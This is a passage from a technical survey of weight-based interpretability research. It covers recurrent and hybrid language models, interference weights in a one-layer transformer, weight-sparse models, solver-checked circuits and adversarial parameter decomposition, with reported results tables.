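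Suppose there is no general decay, every write has full strength, and keys have length 1. A later token with the key $(0,1)$ leaves a memory stored under $(1,0)$ unchanged, but a token with the key $(1,0)$ erases it. The order of later tokens also matters. If the value 1 is stored under $(0,1)$, and the next two keys are $(1,0)$ and then $(0.6,0.8)$, a query of $(1,0)$ gets -0.48 from that memory. If the two keys come in the opposite order, the query gets zero from it. In Mamba-1 and Mamba-2, by contrast, swapping two intervening steps would leave the total decay unchanged.

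Rochau's general rule is that one fixed set of coordinates can separate the state into independent parts for every text only if all the possible transitions commute and each can be made diagonal. Mamba-1, Mamba-2, ordinary gated linear attention and, if complex numbers are allowed, Mamba-3 meet this condition, but DeltaNet and RWKV-7 generally do not. Their weights still define the product of transitions exactly, but a total elapsed time for each coordinate does not summarize that product.

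A simpler formula can work well on a recorded run. In *WriteSAE*, Young (2026) trained a sparse autoencoder on the memory of Qwen3.5-0.8B and predicted how adding one of its learned patterns would change a later token's logit. The formula multiplies the product of all the decay factors since the write by how well the later query matches the pattern and by how well the pattern matches the token's row of the unembedding matrix. For eight patterns, the median $R^2$ between predicted and measured changes was 0.98.

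The formula ignores selective erasure, so it works best when later keys are nearly at right angles to the pattern. The decay factors, the query and the patterns all come from running the model. When Young repeated the training with different random seeds, fewer than 1% of the patterns closely matched, so the patterns are not fixed parts of the model either. The formula also failed on Mamba-2.

### Recurrent layers in hybrid models

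Hybrid models combine recurrent layers with a few attention layers, which still have query-key matrices. If only the attention layers retrieved information, an analyst studying retrieval could focus on those matrices. *Some Attention is All You Need for Retrieval* (2025) tests a strict version of this idea, that state-space layers contribute nothing to retrieval.

There is good evidence that attention and recurrence play different roles in hybrid models. In *What Attention Recalls and Recurrence Controls in Hybrid Language Models*, Afendulev, Dontsov and colleagues (2026) had Qwen3.5 and Falcon-H1 read a text, then kept only the attention memory or only the recurrent memory while the models answered. With only the attention memory, exact retrieval kept 64% to 98% of its full accuracy, but the models answered in the right language just 1% of the time. With only the recurrent memory, exact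 retrieval fell to zero, but the language was right 70% to 80% of the time. *Balancing Memory Pathways* (2026) similarly found that removing attention from Qwen3.5 hurt question answering more, while removing recurrence hurt general language modeling more.

Recurrent layers can supply the query that attention needs. Zeng, Feng and Chen (2026), in *Who Asks, Who Answers*, gave Qwen3.5-9B a list of eight key-value pairs and asked for one value. They then replaced the output of one block of three recurrent layers, at the last position only, with the output from a prompt about a different key. The model answered the other prompt's question in 99% of cases. Replacing the block's recurrent state had the same effect, but replacing its current input had none. The next attention layer's query-key matrix is fixed, but what the layer looks up depends on the recurrent state built from the text.

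Removing the first recurrent block reduced accuracy to 1%, but replacing it with a single linear map, applied to each token separately, restored accuracy to 100%. Zeng and colleagues fitted the map to recorded activations, so it did not come from the weights alone. The replacement also raised perplexity on ordinary text from 10.6 to 44.7. A fixed matrix can therefore replace this block on one task, but it doesn't describe what else the block does.

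In Qwen3.5-0.8B, a linear map could not replace the block that builds the query: accuracy was 28%, about the same as with the block removed. A block from Granite 4.0, which uses Mamba-2 instead of Gated DeltaNet, restored accuracy to 95% once the researchers fitted linear maps between the two models' representations. So layers with different update rules and separately trained weights can play the same role, and an analyst can't infer a layer's role from its update rule.

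Some recurrent layers also retrieve information themselves. *The Key Handoff* (Kale, Baser and Vishwanath, 2026) tested hybrid models on questions that need two facts, such as who owns a ball and where that person is. In most of these models, though, recurrent layers carried the owner's name to an attention layer, which looked up the place. In Nemotron-H, attention accounted for 95% of the step from name to answer on one task, although only four of the 28 layers that move information between tokens use attention.

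Kale and colleagues then wrote a different fact into the memory of recurrent layers that come after the last attention layer, where no attention head could retrieve it. In four of seven hybrids, this multiplied the odds of the corresponding answer by 1.3 to 2.7. The other three showed no effect, and neither architecture nor training explained the difference. An analyst therefore cannot tell from a hybrid's layout whether its query-key matrices account for all of its retrieval.

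## Are weights readable when the architecture is simple?

Rotary embeddings, gating, routing and recurrence all make weights harder to interpret. To find out how much of the difficulty they cause, we need a model without them. Turner, Wu and Batson (2026) trained one at Anthropic for *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*. It has 2.9 million parameters and a single layer, with four attention heads and an ordinary ReLU MLP. Each position starts with a token's embedding plus a fixed position vector, and the model has no normalization. Apart from the softmax and the ReLU, every path through the model is a fixed product of matrices.

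### From 2.9 million parameters to 331 million virtual weights

MLP neurons often mix several concepts, so Turner and colleagues first replaced them with the 4,096 features of a transcoder. A transcoder is a second network that learns to reproduce the MLP's output from its input, using only a few active features at a time. They then multiplied the weights along every path between tokens, positions, features and logits. The vocabulary has 4,096 tokens and the model reads up to 1,024 positions, which gives 5,120 possible inputs.

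| Virtual weights | Number of entries | Total |
|---|---|---|
| Input to logit | 5,120 × 4,096 | 21.0 million |
| Input to feature | 5,120 × 4,096 | 21.0 million |
| Feature to logit | 4,096 × 4,096 | 16.8 million |
| Attended input to logit | 4 heads × 5,120 × 4,096 | 83.9 million |
| Attended input to feature | 4 heads × 5,120 × 4,096 | 83.9 million |
| Query input with key input | 4 heads × 5,120 × 5,120 | 104.9 million |

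These 331 million virtual weights reproduce the original model exactly, once a correction at each token makes up for the transcoder's errors. But training could not set them independently, because they all pass through a residual stream with only 256 dimensions.

Suppose a language has five tokens, each always followed by one particular token, and the model's residual stream has two dimensions. If the model spreads five directions evenly around a circle, each token has a virtual weight of 1 to its correct successor, 0.31 to two wrong tokens, and -0.81 to the other two. With five dimensions, all four weights to wrong tokens could be zero. The two weights of 0.31 are interference weights, which are irrelevant or harmful to the model's predictions.

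### Effectiveness and helpfulness

Turner and colleagues measure two things about each virtual weight. Its effectiveness is an estimate of how much the output probabilities would change without it. Its helpfulness is how much the average loss would rise without it, so a harmful weight has negative helpfulness. Suppose a weight $w$ connects a source with activation $s$ to the logit of token $j$, and the model gives that token probability $p_j$. Averaging over text, the two measures are

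$$\text{effectiveness}=\tfrac12\,w^2\,\mathbb E\big[s^2\,p_j(1-p_j)\big],$$

$$\text{helpfulness}=\mathbb E\Big[\ln\!\big(1-p_j(1-e^{-sw})\big)+sw\,[\,j\text{ comes next}\,]\Big],$$

where the last bracket is 1 if true and 0 if false. (Weights that lead to features or attention scores need longer formulas.)

A virtual weight of 2 from a token that is present ($s=1$) contributes 0.18 to effectiveness when the model gives token $j$ a probability of 10%. Removing the weight would raise the loss by 1.91 nats if $j$ comes next and lower it by 0.09 nats if not. If other parts of the model reduce the probability of $j$ to 0.01%, the same weight contributes only 0.0002 to effectiveness. We therefore cannot distinguish the two cases by the size of the virtual weight.

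The one-layer model can complete the word "ACETYLCHOLINE" by predicting "E" after "IN". However, the largest virtual weight from "IN" to any logit promotes "utions", which never follows "IN" in the training data. The second term in the helpfulness formula is therefore always zero for this weight, and the first is always negative, so the weight can only make predictions worse. It does little damage because its effectiveness is about 1,000 times lower than that of the most effective weights from "IN". Sorting by effectiveness puts "T" first and "E" second, and the other top entries are also plausible capitalized endings.

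This example does not depend on the transcoder, because the path goes directly from a token to a logit. The most prominent answer is wrong even for this simplest kind of weight-based question.

### Why size does not show which weights matter

Large virtual weights are sometimes the right ones to look at. One feature in the model responds to Chinese text, and its largest weights, which promote the Chinese full stop and the bytes that begin Chinese characters, are helpful. Another feature responds to the ends of words in European languages, especially French, but its largest weights promote Arabic-script tokens and are ineffective or harmful.

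Weights can also cancel one another. A third feature responds to newlines in code, although its largest positive inputs come from positions. Position reaches the feature both directly and through attention, and the two contributions add up to a nearly constant value. An analyst who looked at only one of these paths would wrongly conclude that the feature tracks location in the text. Attention also brings in a similar signal for newlines and other whitespace, but the other whitespace tokens have strong negative weights to the feature, which suppress the signal for everything except newlines.

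Weight sizes also vary too little to be informative. Among the weights from "IN" to the logits, the median size is about a third of the maximum, but the median effectiveness is 10,000 times smaller than the maximum.

Effectiveness is a better guide, though it does not always separate helpful weights from harmful ones. In a sample of 1,111 weights, both kinds occurred at moderate effectiveness, but only helpful weights reached the highest values. In each of the six groups, the most effective helpful weight had at least ten times the effectiveness of any harmful one.

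### How much can we remove?

If most virtual weights were interference, we could remove them and read what was left. Turner and colleagues removed the least effective weights first and measured the loss on new text.

| Virtual weights removed | Rise in loss, in nats | Weights remaining |
|---|---|---|
| 45% | 0.0001 | 182 million |
| 70% | 0.01 | 99 million |
| 85% | 0.07 (under 0.1) | 50 million |

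Removing the smallest weights first did far worse at every level of removal. Even the better method, though, leaves 50 million weights to explain a model with 2.9 million parameters. Removing 99% of the weights brings their number close to the original parameter count but makes predictions much worse.

A better measure of importance would probably not help much. In a random sample of 7,765 virtual weights, 47.6% had positive average helpfulness. Most of these help very little, and by a looser standard about 2.4% of the weights provide 90% of the total helpfulness. That is still 8 million weights, and the estimate ignores the effect of removing many weights together. Turner and colleagues suspect that the model looks dense because they describe it in the wrong units. For instance, it may work with languages or parts of speech instead of individual tokens. Learned weight components are another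 possible unit, but Turner and colleagues expect similar interference there.

Both measures also require data. Turner and colleagues used 537 million tokens to estimate effectiveness and about 1 billion to estimate helpfulness for the random sample. So although the virtual weights come from the parameters alone, the parameters aren't enough to decide which ones to believe. Olah, Turner and Conerly (2025) report in *A Toy Model of Interference Weights* that avoiding interference weights was their main reason for studying attribution graphs, which explain one prompt at a time.

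### Comparing heads in GPT-2 Small

Interference is also a problem for questions about whole attention heads. GPT-2 Small has 12 layers and predates rotary embeddings and gated MLPs, but it uses normalization. Yamagiwa and colleagues used this model to compare composition scores with the projection kernel, their measure of subspace overlap.

If the columns of $U$ and $U'$ are perpendicular unit vectors that span the subspaces of two heads, the projection kernel is

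$$\lVert U^\top U'\rVert_F^2=\sum_i\cos^2\theta_i ,$$

where the $\theta_i$ are the angles between the subspaces. For GPT-2 Small's 64-dimensional heads, it ranges from 0 (no overlap) to 64 (the same subspace). Two random subspaces of the 768-dimensional stream would score about 5.3.

Yamagiwa and colleagues labeled 36 of the 144 heads by role, based largely on an earlier study of how the model identifies the recipient in a sentence with two names. They ranked pairs of heads by each measure and tested whether the labeled heads appeared near the top. The table gives the area under the precision-recall curve, where 1 is perfect. Since a quarter of the heads have labels, a random ranking would score roughly 0.25.

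| Measure | Output to query | Output to key | Output to value | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Projection kernel | 0.446 | 0.451 | 0.289 | 0.395 |
| Linear CKA | 0.337 | 0.323 | 0.409 | 0.356 |
| Procrustes similarity | 0.328 | 0.269 | 0.428 | 0.342 |
| Composition score | 0.227 | 0.352 | 0.215 | 0.265 |

On average, composition scores are barely better than chance at this task. The projection kernel is clearly better, but it does worse than two general-purpose similarity measures on connections from outputs to values. It also gives low scores to some connections that the earlier study found by experiment, such as those from induction heads to the keys of the heads that suppress the wrong name. (The labels cover only one task, so a pair that counts as a mistake here could be doing something else.)

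Composition scores are also sensitive to routine preprocessing that doesn't change what the model computes. This preprocessing folds the normalization gains into the weights and removes the part of each component's output that normalization would subtract anyway. Afterward, 57 of the 60 strongest connections by projection kernel were still in the top 60. Yamagiwa and colleagues report that only 18 of the top 60 by composition score stayed there, although their breakdown by type adds up to 16. TransformerLens, a popular interpretability library, preprocesses weights by default, so two analysts could draw very different diagrams of the same model depending on how they loaded it.

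Folding in gains can tilt a subspace, so the projection kernel's stability here is an experimental result, not a guarantee. The kernel also doesn't show what a head does. Yamagiwa and colleagues used it to identify one head in the fifth layer as a hub with strong connections to many others, then ran the model to learn that this head tends to attend to the current token.

### Training models with few nonzero weights

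We can also try to prevent interference during training. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025), Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI trained GPT-2-style models on Python code, setting all but the largest entries of each weight matrix to zero after every training step. In the sparsest models, only about 1 weight in 1,000 is nonzero. Most of the models have no position embeddings, and their normalization gains can be folded into the weights without adding nonzero entries.

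Sparsity also reduces the ambiguity between equivalent sets of weights. Rotating a sparse model's residual stream would fill in most of the zeros in its weights, so an analyst can meaningfully ask what an individual stream dimension represents.

To measure readability, Gao and colleagues used 20 simple tasks, such as choosing the correct quotation mark to close a string. For each task, they searched for the smallest set of components that could perform it with every other component fixed at its average activation. The resulting circuits had about one sixteenth as many connections as those in ordinary models with the same overall loss.

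The circuit for closing strings has nine connections. In the first MLP layer, one neuron detects an opening quotation mark, and another is positive for double marks and negative for single ones. A later attention head uses the detector to find the mark and copies its type to the end of the string. The circuit's main components have 41 connections to the whole network, so Gao and colleagues think someone could find the circuit from the weights without knowing the task. They are less hopeful about a circuit that counts nested brackets, whose components have about 1,500 connections.

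Researchers used the bracket circuit to predict a failure. The circuit measures nesting depth by averaging a signal over all the preceding tokens, so a long list should dilute the signal and make the model close a nested list with too few brackets. The full model made this mistake, and so did ordinary models of similar ability. Auditors want this kind of answer because it identifies in advance inputs on which the model will fail.

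### Are the small circuits faithful?

A small circuit may not be the one the model uses. In *Weight-sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful*, Drori (2026) repeated the experiments on models trained on simple stories and confirmed that sparse models usually have smaller circuits. But Drori also found a circuit for a nonsense task, predicting "is" after a male name and "when" after a female one. About 30 components were enough for over 95% accuracy, compared with about 10 for choosing "he" or "she".

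In another test, Drori ran the search 100 times for a task in which the correct pronoun refers to the first of two people, using only sentences in which the two people had different genders. Many of the resulting circuits gave the wrong answer whenever the genders matched, although the full model gives the correct pronoun an average probability of 81% in those cases.

Normalization is part of the problem. Removing most components shrinks the residual stream, so the final normalization divides by a smaller number and amplifies whatever remains. A few components that originally contributed little can then determine the answer. Holding the divisors at their original values produced much larger circuits, but these did not reliably generalize better. Drori concludes that the search method is flawed, and leaves open whether training with sparse weights is a good idea.

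In *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026) avoid the search by studying one weight at a time. They set a weight to zero, collect the tokens where the model's predictions change most, and have a language model write a short rule describing those tokens. A weight passes if restoring it only where the rule applies recovers at least 75% of its effect, and restoring it everywhere else recovers at most 25%. The rule must also apply to at most half of all tokens and keep working on new text.

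| Model | Nonzero MLP weights that reliably pass |
|---|---|
| Sparse model trained on code (Gao and colleagues) | 15% |
| Sparse model trained on stories (Drori) | 9.6% |
| Ordinary model trained on stories (Drori) | 1.5% |
| Pythia-70M | 0.4% |

The two models trained on stories have the same architecture, so the difference between 9.6% and 1.5% comes from the sparsity constraint. The paper's abstract reports a higher range for sparse models, 12% to 31%. Either way, most of the nonzero weights remain unexplained, though the rules can describe only nearby tokens and would miss weights that respond to broader meaning. A rule also describes only when a weight matters, not what it computes. Finding a rule requires running the model.

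Gao and colleagues estimate that sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation, for both training and use, as ordinary models of similar ability. Current chips are built to multiply dense blocks of numbers, so they gain little speed from scattered zeros. Gao and colleagues could not scale past tens of millions of nonzero parameters while keeping the models readable, and they think such models are unlikely ever to match frontier models.

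### Removing normalization and checking circuits with a solver

Other changes have far smaller drawbacks. *Towards Verifiable Transformers* (Somani, 2026) modified a model the size of GPT-2 Small so that a solver, a program that proves or refutes mathematical statements, could check claims about its circuits. Somani replaced softmax with sparsemax, which gives many tokens exactly zero attention, and used an MLP activation made of two straight lines. Then, over 5,000 further training steps, Somani replaced the divisor in each of the model's 25 normalization layers with a constant and folded it into the weights.

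Removing normalization raised the loss by 0.0087 nats, from 3.1969 to 3.2056. Baroni and colleagues had already removed it from GPT-2 models with softmax. The final model's loss was 0.0716 higher than that of a standard GPT-2 trained on the same data, mostly because of sparsemax. Bilinear MLPs also add little to the loss.

Without normalization at the end, the logits are a linear function of the final residual stream. Suppose the correct token $y$ leads a competitor $t$ by a margin $m$, and their unembedding vectors are $u_y$ and $u_t$. If every dimension of the stream changes by at most $\epsilon$, the correct token still wins as long as

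$$m>\epsilon\,\lVert u_y-u_t\rVert_1 ,$$

where the right-hand side adds up the absolute differences between the two vectors. For example, if the margin is 2 and the differences add up to 100, no change smaller than 0.02 per dimension can alter the choice. The unembedding vectors come from the weights, but the margin comes from a particular prompt.

Attention was still too hard for the solver, because the query-key matrix multiplies two vectors that both depend on the input. Somani therefore replaced the selected heads with short programs that use the tokens and their positions to choose where to attend, and further trained only these heads' value and output weights. The final circuit for closing strings has three connections, running from the embedding through the first MLP and one program head to the logits. The software proved in 67 seconds that the circuit chooses the right quotation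 mark on all 1,280 test prompts, and that changing its final stream by up to 0.01 per dimension would not alter the choice.

This proof covers a modified circuit on a fixed list of prompts, and Somani found a counterexample outside the list. The full model also has another way to do the task, since it still chose correctly on 1,256 of the prompts after Somani disabled both heads that the programs had replaced. An auditor could not infer from the proof what the full model would do on a new prompt.

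Somani also looked for circuits in the model before installing the programs, and these results are more informative about architecture. A circuit with 17 connections closed strings correctly on 511 of 512 new prompts. For choosing between square and curly closing brackets, the only circuit that was right on all 512 used all 144 of the model's heads. Both tasks require the model to find an opening symbol and copy its type, and both circuits come from the same network, so the architecture cannot explain why the bracket circuit is so much more spread out.

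### Separating superposition from architecture

In the one-layer model, a question such as "how strongly does 'IN' directly promote 'utions'?" meets the first requirement for being well-posed, because its answer is one fixed number.

The one-layer model also meets the second condition, with a small qualification. Adding the same vector to every token embedding and subtracting it from every position vector would change the weights from tokens to logits but not the model's behavior. The one-layer model avoids this problem because its position vectors are fixed. In a model that learns its position vectors, such as GPT-2, an analyst would first need to choose a convention, such as making the token embeddings average to zero.

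The answer fails the third requirement, that it constrain behavior. The number is exact and large, but it has almost no effect on the model's outputs. Superposition causes this failure, and would cause it in any model that has to fit more features into its stream than the stream has dimensions.

Newer architectures mainly break the first requirement, and the two problems then compound each other. With rotary embeddings, the one-layer model would need a separate table of query-key virtual weights for each of 1,024 offsets. With four heads and a vocabulary of 4,096 tokens, each table would have 67 million entries, for a total of about 69 billion. Using two fixed matrices for each of a head's 32 planes would reduce this to 4.3 billion, still 13 times as many as all the virtual weights in the original model. Any of these weights could be an interference weight, and its effect could depend on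 the offset.

The two causes partly overlap, because the width of the residual stream is itself a design choice. Gao and colleagues found that widening a sparse model while keeping the number of nonzero weights fixed improved both its predictions and its readability. Widening an ordinary model adds parameters throughout, and the model may use the extra width to represent more features instead of separating the ones it has.

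## Can learned decompositions restore fixed objects in the weights?

Turner and colleagues suspected that their one-layer model looked dense because they had described it in the wrong units. Parameter decomposition tries to learn better units. It splits each weight matrix into simple parts, chosen so that the model uses only a few of them on any one input. The parts would be the same for every input and position, so they might replace some of the fixed objects that newer architectures removed.

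### Splitting a matrix into parts

The simplest kind of matrix has rank one. It can be written $u v^\top$, and it reads one direction $v$ and writes one direction $u$. Parameter decomposition writes a weight matrix as

$$W=\sum_c u_c v_c^\top+\Delta ,$$

where $\Delta$ is a remainder that training keeps small. The sum may have more parts than $W$ has rows or columns, which leaves room for features in superposition.

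Many different sums give the same matrix. For example,

$$\begin{pmatrix}1&0\\0&1\end{pmatrix}=\begin{pmatrix}1&0\\0&0\end{pmatrix}+\begin{pmatrix}0&0\\0&1\end{pmatrix}=\tfrac12\begin{pmatrix}1&1\\1&1\end{pmatrix}+\tfrac12\begin{pmatrix}1&-1\\-1&1\end{pmatrix}.$$

If the only inputs are "cat", $(1,0)$, and "dog", $(0,1)$, each input needs one part of the first split but both parts of the second. If the inputs are instead $(1,1)$ and $(1,-1)$, each needs both parts of the first split but only one part of the second. Parameter decomposition looks for the split in which each input needs the fewest parts, so it would split this matrix differently for the two sets of inputs.

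Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, introduced adversarial parameter decomposition (VPD), the first version to split a whole language model. They train a second network alongside the parts. At each token, it gives every part a causal importance $g$, from 0 (removable) to 1 (needed in full), and training pushes these numbers down. The model then runs with each part multiplied by

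$$m=g+(1-g)\,r,\qquad 0\le r\le 1 .$$

A part with $g=1$ always stays at full strength, while a part with $g=0$ can have any strength from 0 to 1. The remainder always counts as removable. The model's output probabilities should barely change whatever the values of $r$. Training draws some values of $r$ at random and uses an optimizer to find others that are as damaging as possible. Another penalty discourages parts that many tokens need, because one part could otherwise do two unrelated jobs.

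Requiring that unneeded parts be removable in any combination is much stricter than requiring that they be removable all at once. Suppose a decomposition writes a single weight of 1 as $1+5-5$ and marks only the first part as needed. Removing the other two together leaves the correct weight, but removing only the $-5$ leaves 6. A decomposition could even have a separate part for every training text, each reproducing the model's output on that text alone. This lookup table would pass a test that removed all the unneeded parts together, but would fail if parts made for other texts were left in.

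*Interpretability in Parameter Space* (2025) introduced the first method and tested it on three toy models. The method used gradients to estimate which parts mattered. Each part was a vector as large as the whole model, which made the method computationally demanding. *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (2025) replaced the gradient estimates, which are often inaccurate, with random removals. It also introduced rank-one parts that researchers can group afterward. When Bushnaq and colleagues trained decompositions with random removals alone, an optimizer could still find combinations of removals that made the output worse than random. VPD therefore trains against such combinations.

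### A language model in 10,000 parts

Bushnaq and colleagues decomposed a four-layer model with 67 million parameters, six attention heads per layer, rotary embeddings, RMSNorm and ungated MLPs. Of the 38,912 available parts, about 10,000 were still in use after training, and an average token needed 205 of them. The last column shows the fraction of the original training compute needed to reach the same loss.

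| Version of the model | Loss | Share of training compute |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 2.71 | 100% |
| All parts, without the remainder | 2.72 | 82% |
| Unneeded parts at random strengths | 2.84 | 27% |
| Only parts with importance above zero | 2.94 | 12% |

The parts add up to almost the whole model, but the few that each token supposedly needs leave out a good deal.

The decomposition also withstands only a weak adversary. The most damaging combination found after 20 optimization steps changed the output by a KL divergence (a measure of the difference between two sets of probabilities) of 0.83, which rose to 3.8 after 80 steps and 40 after 320. Bushnaq and colleagues want more robustness but do not know how much is enough. They argue that complete robustness would be too strict, because inactive circuits in a model with superposition add small amounts of noise that mostly cancel. An adversary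 could remove only the noise that pushes one way, which would make those circuits look important.

They compared VPD with transcoders, which imitate the MLPs. When each method was trained in its usual way, VPD raised the loss less for a given number of active units, under three ways of counting them. But VPD trains on the model's final output, whereas transcoders usually train on each layer's output. When the researchers trained transcoders on the final output too, VPD's advantage disappeared, though these transcoders worked well only under the conditions used in training. The table shows how much the loss rose when each method replaced all four MLPs.

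| Method | Each layer gets its original input | Each layer gets input altered by earlier replacements |
|---|---|---|
| Per-layer transcoders trained on original inputs | As low as 0.18 | 2.9 to 3.5 |
| Per-layer transcoders trained on altered inputs | 1.6 to 2.2 | As low as 0.32 |
| VPD | 0.32 to 0.42 | 0.32 to 0.42 |

The second row suggests that those transcoders learned to compensate for one another's errors instead of reproducing what each MLP does. VPD has less opportunity to do this because its parts still pass through the model's own nonlinearities.

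To measure interpretability, the researchers showed a language model several texts that activated a part and one that did not, and asked it to find the odd one out. Once they ignored importance values below 0.1, VPD's parts scored about as well as the features of transcoders trained the usual way. When they varied the number of available parts from half to four times the original, VPD still used between 6,500 and 7,000 by this test's count. Transcoders used nearly all the features they were given, often by splitting one feature into several.

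### Query and key parts under rotation

With rotary embeddings, a head has a different query-key matrix at each offset $\delta$. Let the head's query weights have parts $u_cv_c^\top$ and its key weights have parts $u'_{d}v_{d}'^\top$. Leaving out the remainders,

$$W_{QK}(\delta)=W_Q^\top R^{-\delta}W_K=\sum_{c,d}v_c\,\big[u_c^\top R^{-\delta}u'_{d}\big]\,v_{d}'^\top .$$

The bracket is a single number. The directions $v_c$ and $v'_d$, which determine what the parts read from the residual stream, are the same at every offset. The family of matrices therefore becomes a fixed set of reading directions and one curve for each pair of parts. The second attention layer uses 15 query parts and 48 key parts, so each of its heads has 720 curves. Any way of splitting the two matrices would give a similar formula, but people can say what many of these parts respond to.

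Bushnaq and colleagues define the static interaction strength of a pair as

$$I_{cd}(\delta)=\sigma_c\,\sigma'_{d}\;\lVert v_c\rVert\,\lVert v'_{d}\rVert\;u_c^\top R^{-\delta}u'_{d} .$$

The lengths are needed because doubling $v_c$ and halving $u_c$ leaves the part unchanged. The signs $\sigma_c$ and $\sigma'_d$ deal with a similar ambiguity, since reversing both vectors also leaves the part unchanged. An analyst needs to know whether each part's reading, $v\cdot x$, is usually positive or negative to tell whether a pair usually raises or lowers the attention score. Bushnaq and colleagues take this sign from the average reading on tokens where the part is important, and acknowledge that they "cheat slightly" by importing this statistic from data. They also standardize the strengths within each head, because softmax makes raw scores in different heads hard to compare.

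The two parts determine the curve of strength against offset only up to its sign, which depends on the data. Suppose both parts write $(1,0)$ into a plane that turns by 1 radian per token, and both reading vectors have length 1. If both readings are usually positive, the strength at offsets 0 to 3 is 1, 0.54, -0.42 and -0.99. If the key part's reading is usually negative, all four signs reverse, and the pair favors a token three positions back instead of the current one.

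On a particular text, the pair contributes

$$(v_c\cdot x_i)\,\big[u_c^\top R^{-\delta}u'_{d}\big]\,(v'_{d}\cdot x_j)$$

to the score between positions $i$ and $j$, where $x_i$ and $x_j$ are the normalized stream vectors. Bushnaq and colleagues call this the data-dependent interaction strength. Adding it up over all pairs gives the head's attention score, so an analyst can remove one pair from the sum and see how the attention changes.

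### Attention spread across heads

A part of the query or key weights covers all six heads in its layer. Bushnaq and colleagues found no query or key part in the second layer that was confined to one head. This finding alone is weak evidence that heads share computations, so the researchers studied three behaviors in that layer.

The clearest example is attention to the previous token. Several heads attend to it, including one that puts about 60% of its attention there and that an analyst working head by head would call the previous-token head. In several heads, one query part and one key part, both important on more than 96% of tokens, interact strongly at short offsets and weakly or negatively at longer ones. Removing this query part sharply reduced attention to recent tokens in every head that had attended to them strongly, while removing any other query part had no visible effect on the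 average attention pattern. Since both parts are almost always active, the pair resembles the constant vector in Wendler's hand-built previous-token head.

The same query part also interacts with a key part that responds to punctuation, brackets, line breaks and some common words. This key part is important on 16% of tokens. Together, the two parts direct attention to earlier syntax boundaries. One head can attend to boundaries far back in the text, while others attend only to recent ones.

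A third behavior helps detect phrases such as "it is" and "there seems". Its query part responds to linking verbs, including "is", "seems" and "remains". The researchers looked for key parts with a high static interaction strength and found two. One responds to "it", and the other mainly to "there", but also to "here" and "it". The interactions are strongest in one head but also appear in a second. The query part also responds to the verb in "she is", but it is usually unimportant there because no matching key comes before the verb. The detector is crude, since a verb often attends to an unrelated "it" in an earlier sentence.

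The evidence for the boundary and "it is" pairs, which consists of static strengths and contributions to attention on example texts, is weaker than the removal test for the previous-token pair. Still, the "it is" case shows how static strengths can narrow a search before anyone examines a particular text.

### Small circuits and the adversary

Given "The princess lost", the model predicts "her" with probability 0.586. Bushnaq and colleagues found a circuit of only six parts responsible for this prediction. One pathway carries information about gender from "princess", and another uses the verb "lost" to predict a pronoun. With only these six parts, the probability rose to 0.895.

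But when an adversary chose the strengths of the other parts, the probability of "her" fell below 0.0005. A search that included the adversary kept 150 parts, and the adversary still lowered the probability to 0.443. The six parts can produce the answer, but they leave out much of what the model does to suppress other answers. Drori's small circuits in weight-sparse models had a similar problem.

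### Editing the weights

A simple way to edit a part that reads one direction and writes another is to change what it writes. Bushnaq and colleagues found a part in the third MLP layer that is active on the first character of an emoticon, such as a colon, but has little or no activity on colons elsewhere. They replaced its output direction with a multiple of the unembedding direction for "o", and the model then completed emoticons as surprised faces.

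Ordinary fine-tuning of the same matrix with a small low-rank update on 947 training examples caused fewer side effects than the edit at the same success rate. With 10 examples, it caused fewer side effects on nearby tokens but more across the whole dataset. The researchers chose the task because the model seemed to have a few parts devoted to it, and they call the edit a proof of concept.

Vigouroux and Sharkey (2026), in *Targeted Recovery of Weight-Space Mechanisms From Neural Networks*, performed a stricter test on a 12-layer model with 85 million parameters outside the embeddings. Their method finds only the parts that process chosen inputs, here the Python lines "import numpy as np" and "import pandas as pd", and leaves everything else in the remainder. In two pairs of parts, each with one for "numpy" and one for "pandas", they swapped the output directions and rescaled them. As they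 had predicted, the model then completed "import numpy as" with "pd" and "import pandas as" with "np", with little change on most other text. Training had not optimized the parts for such swaps, so the result is good evidence that these parts do what their directions suggest. They caution that short memorized sequences are easy targets.

The targeted method also takes less computation than the full decomposition. Extracting the parts that a four-layer model uses for CSS, the language that styles web pages, took about 7% as much. But someone has to choose the inputs first, so the method is unlikely to reveal behavior on inputs nobody thought to try.

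### How much of this comes from the weights?

The parts and the remainder sum to the original weights, which anyone can check without data. But finding the parts takes a lot of data. VPD's training settings imply about 13 billion tokens, a quarter of what the model was trained on. The dimensions of the network that predicts importance imply about 540 million parameters, eight times as many as the model being decomposed.

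| Object | What determines it |
|---|---|
| Sum of the parts and the remainder | The model's weights |
| Reading and writing directions | The weights, the text used for decomposition and the training run |
| Shape of each interaction curve | The directions and the rotation speeds |
| Whether a pair usually raises or lowers attention | The curve and one sign per part, taken from data |
| Which parts a token needs | The whole text, including later tokens |
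| A pair's contribution to one attention score | The curve and the two stream vectors |

Once training has found the parts, their directions and curves are fixed objects. The curves also avoid the ambiguity between equivalent weights.

A similar ambiguity arises between training runs. When Bushnaq and colleagues repeated the decomposition with different random seeds and matched the most similar parts, the average cosine similarity was 0.48 for writing directions and 0.52 for reading directions, compared with about 0.13 for untrained parts. For complete rank-one parts, the average was 0.28. Per-layer transcoders scored 0.81 with the usual training and 0.44 when trained on the final output. Bushnaq and colleagues suspect that a network may have many equally good decompositions. If so, the question "which part detects 'it'?" has a fixed answer within one decomposition but may not have one for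 the model. Vigouroux and Sharkey report strong agreement between two runs on their two Python prompts, a much narrower target.

### Larger models

Independent tests on larger models are less encouraging. *Weights Read and Write Features* (Cao, Pruinelli and Thai, 2026) applied VPD and its own method, ASPD, to one matrix from each of three models. It used the same kind of odd-one-out test, in which guessing scores 0.20.

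| Method | GPT-2 Small, MLP input | Gemma-2-2B, MLP output | Qwen-3-8B, attention output |
|---|---|---|---|
| VPD | 0.37 | 0.20 | 0.22 |
| VPD, also trained to match the matrix's output | 0.43 | 0.25 | 0.24 |
| Transcoder treated as a decomposition | 0.54 | 0.29 | 0.60 |
| ASPD | 0.68 | 0.62 | 0.57 |

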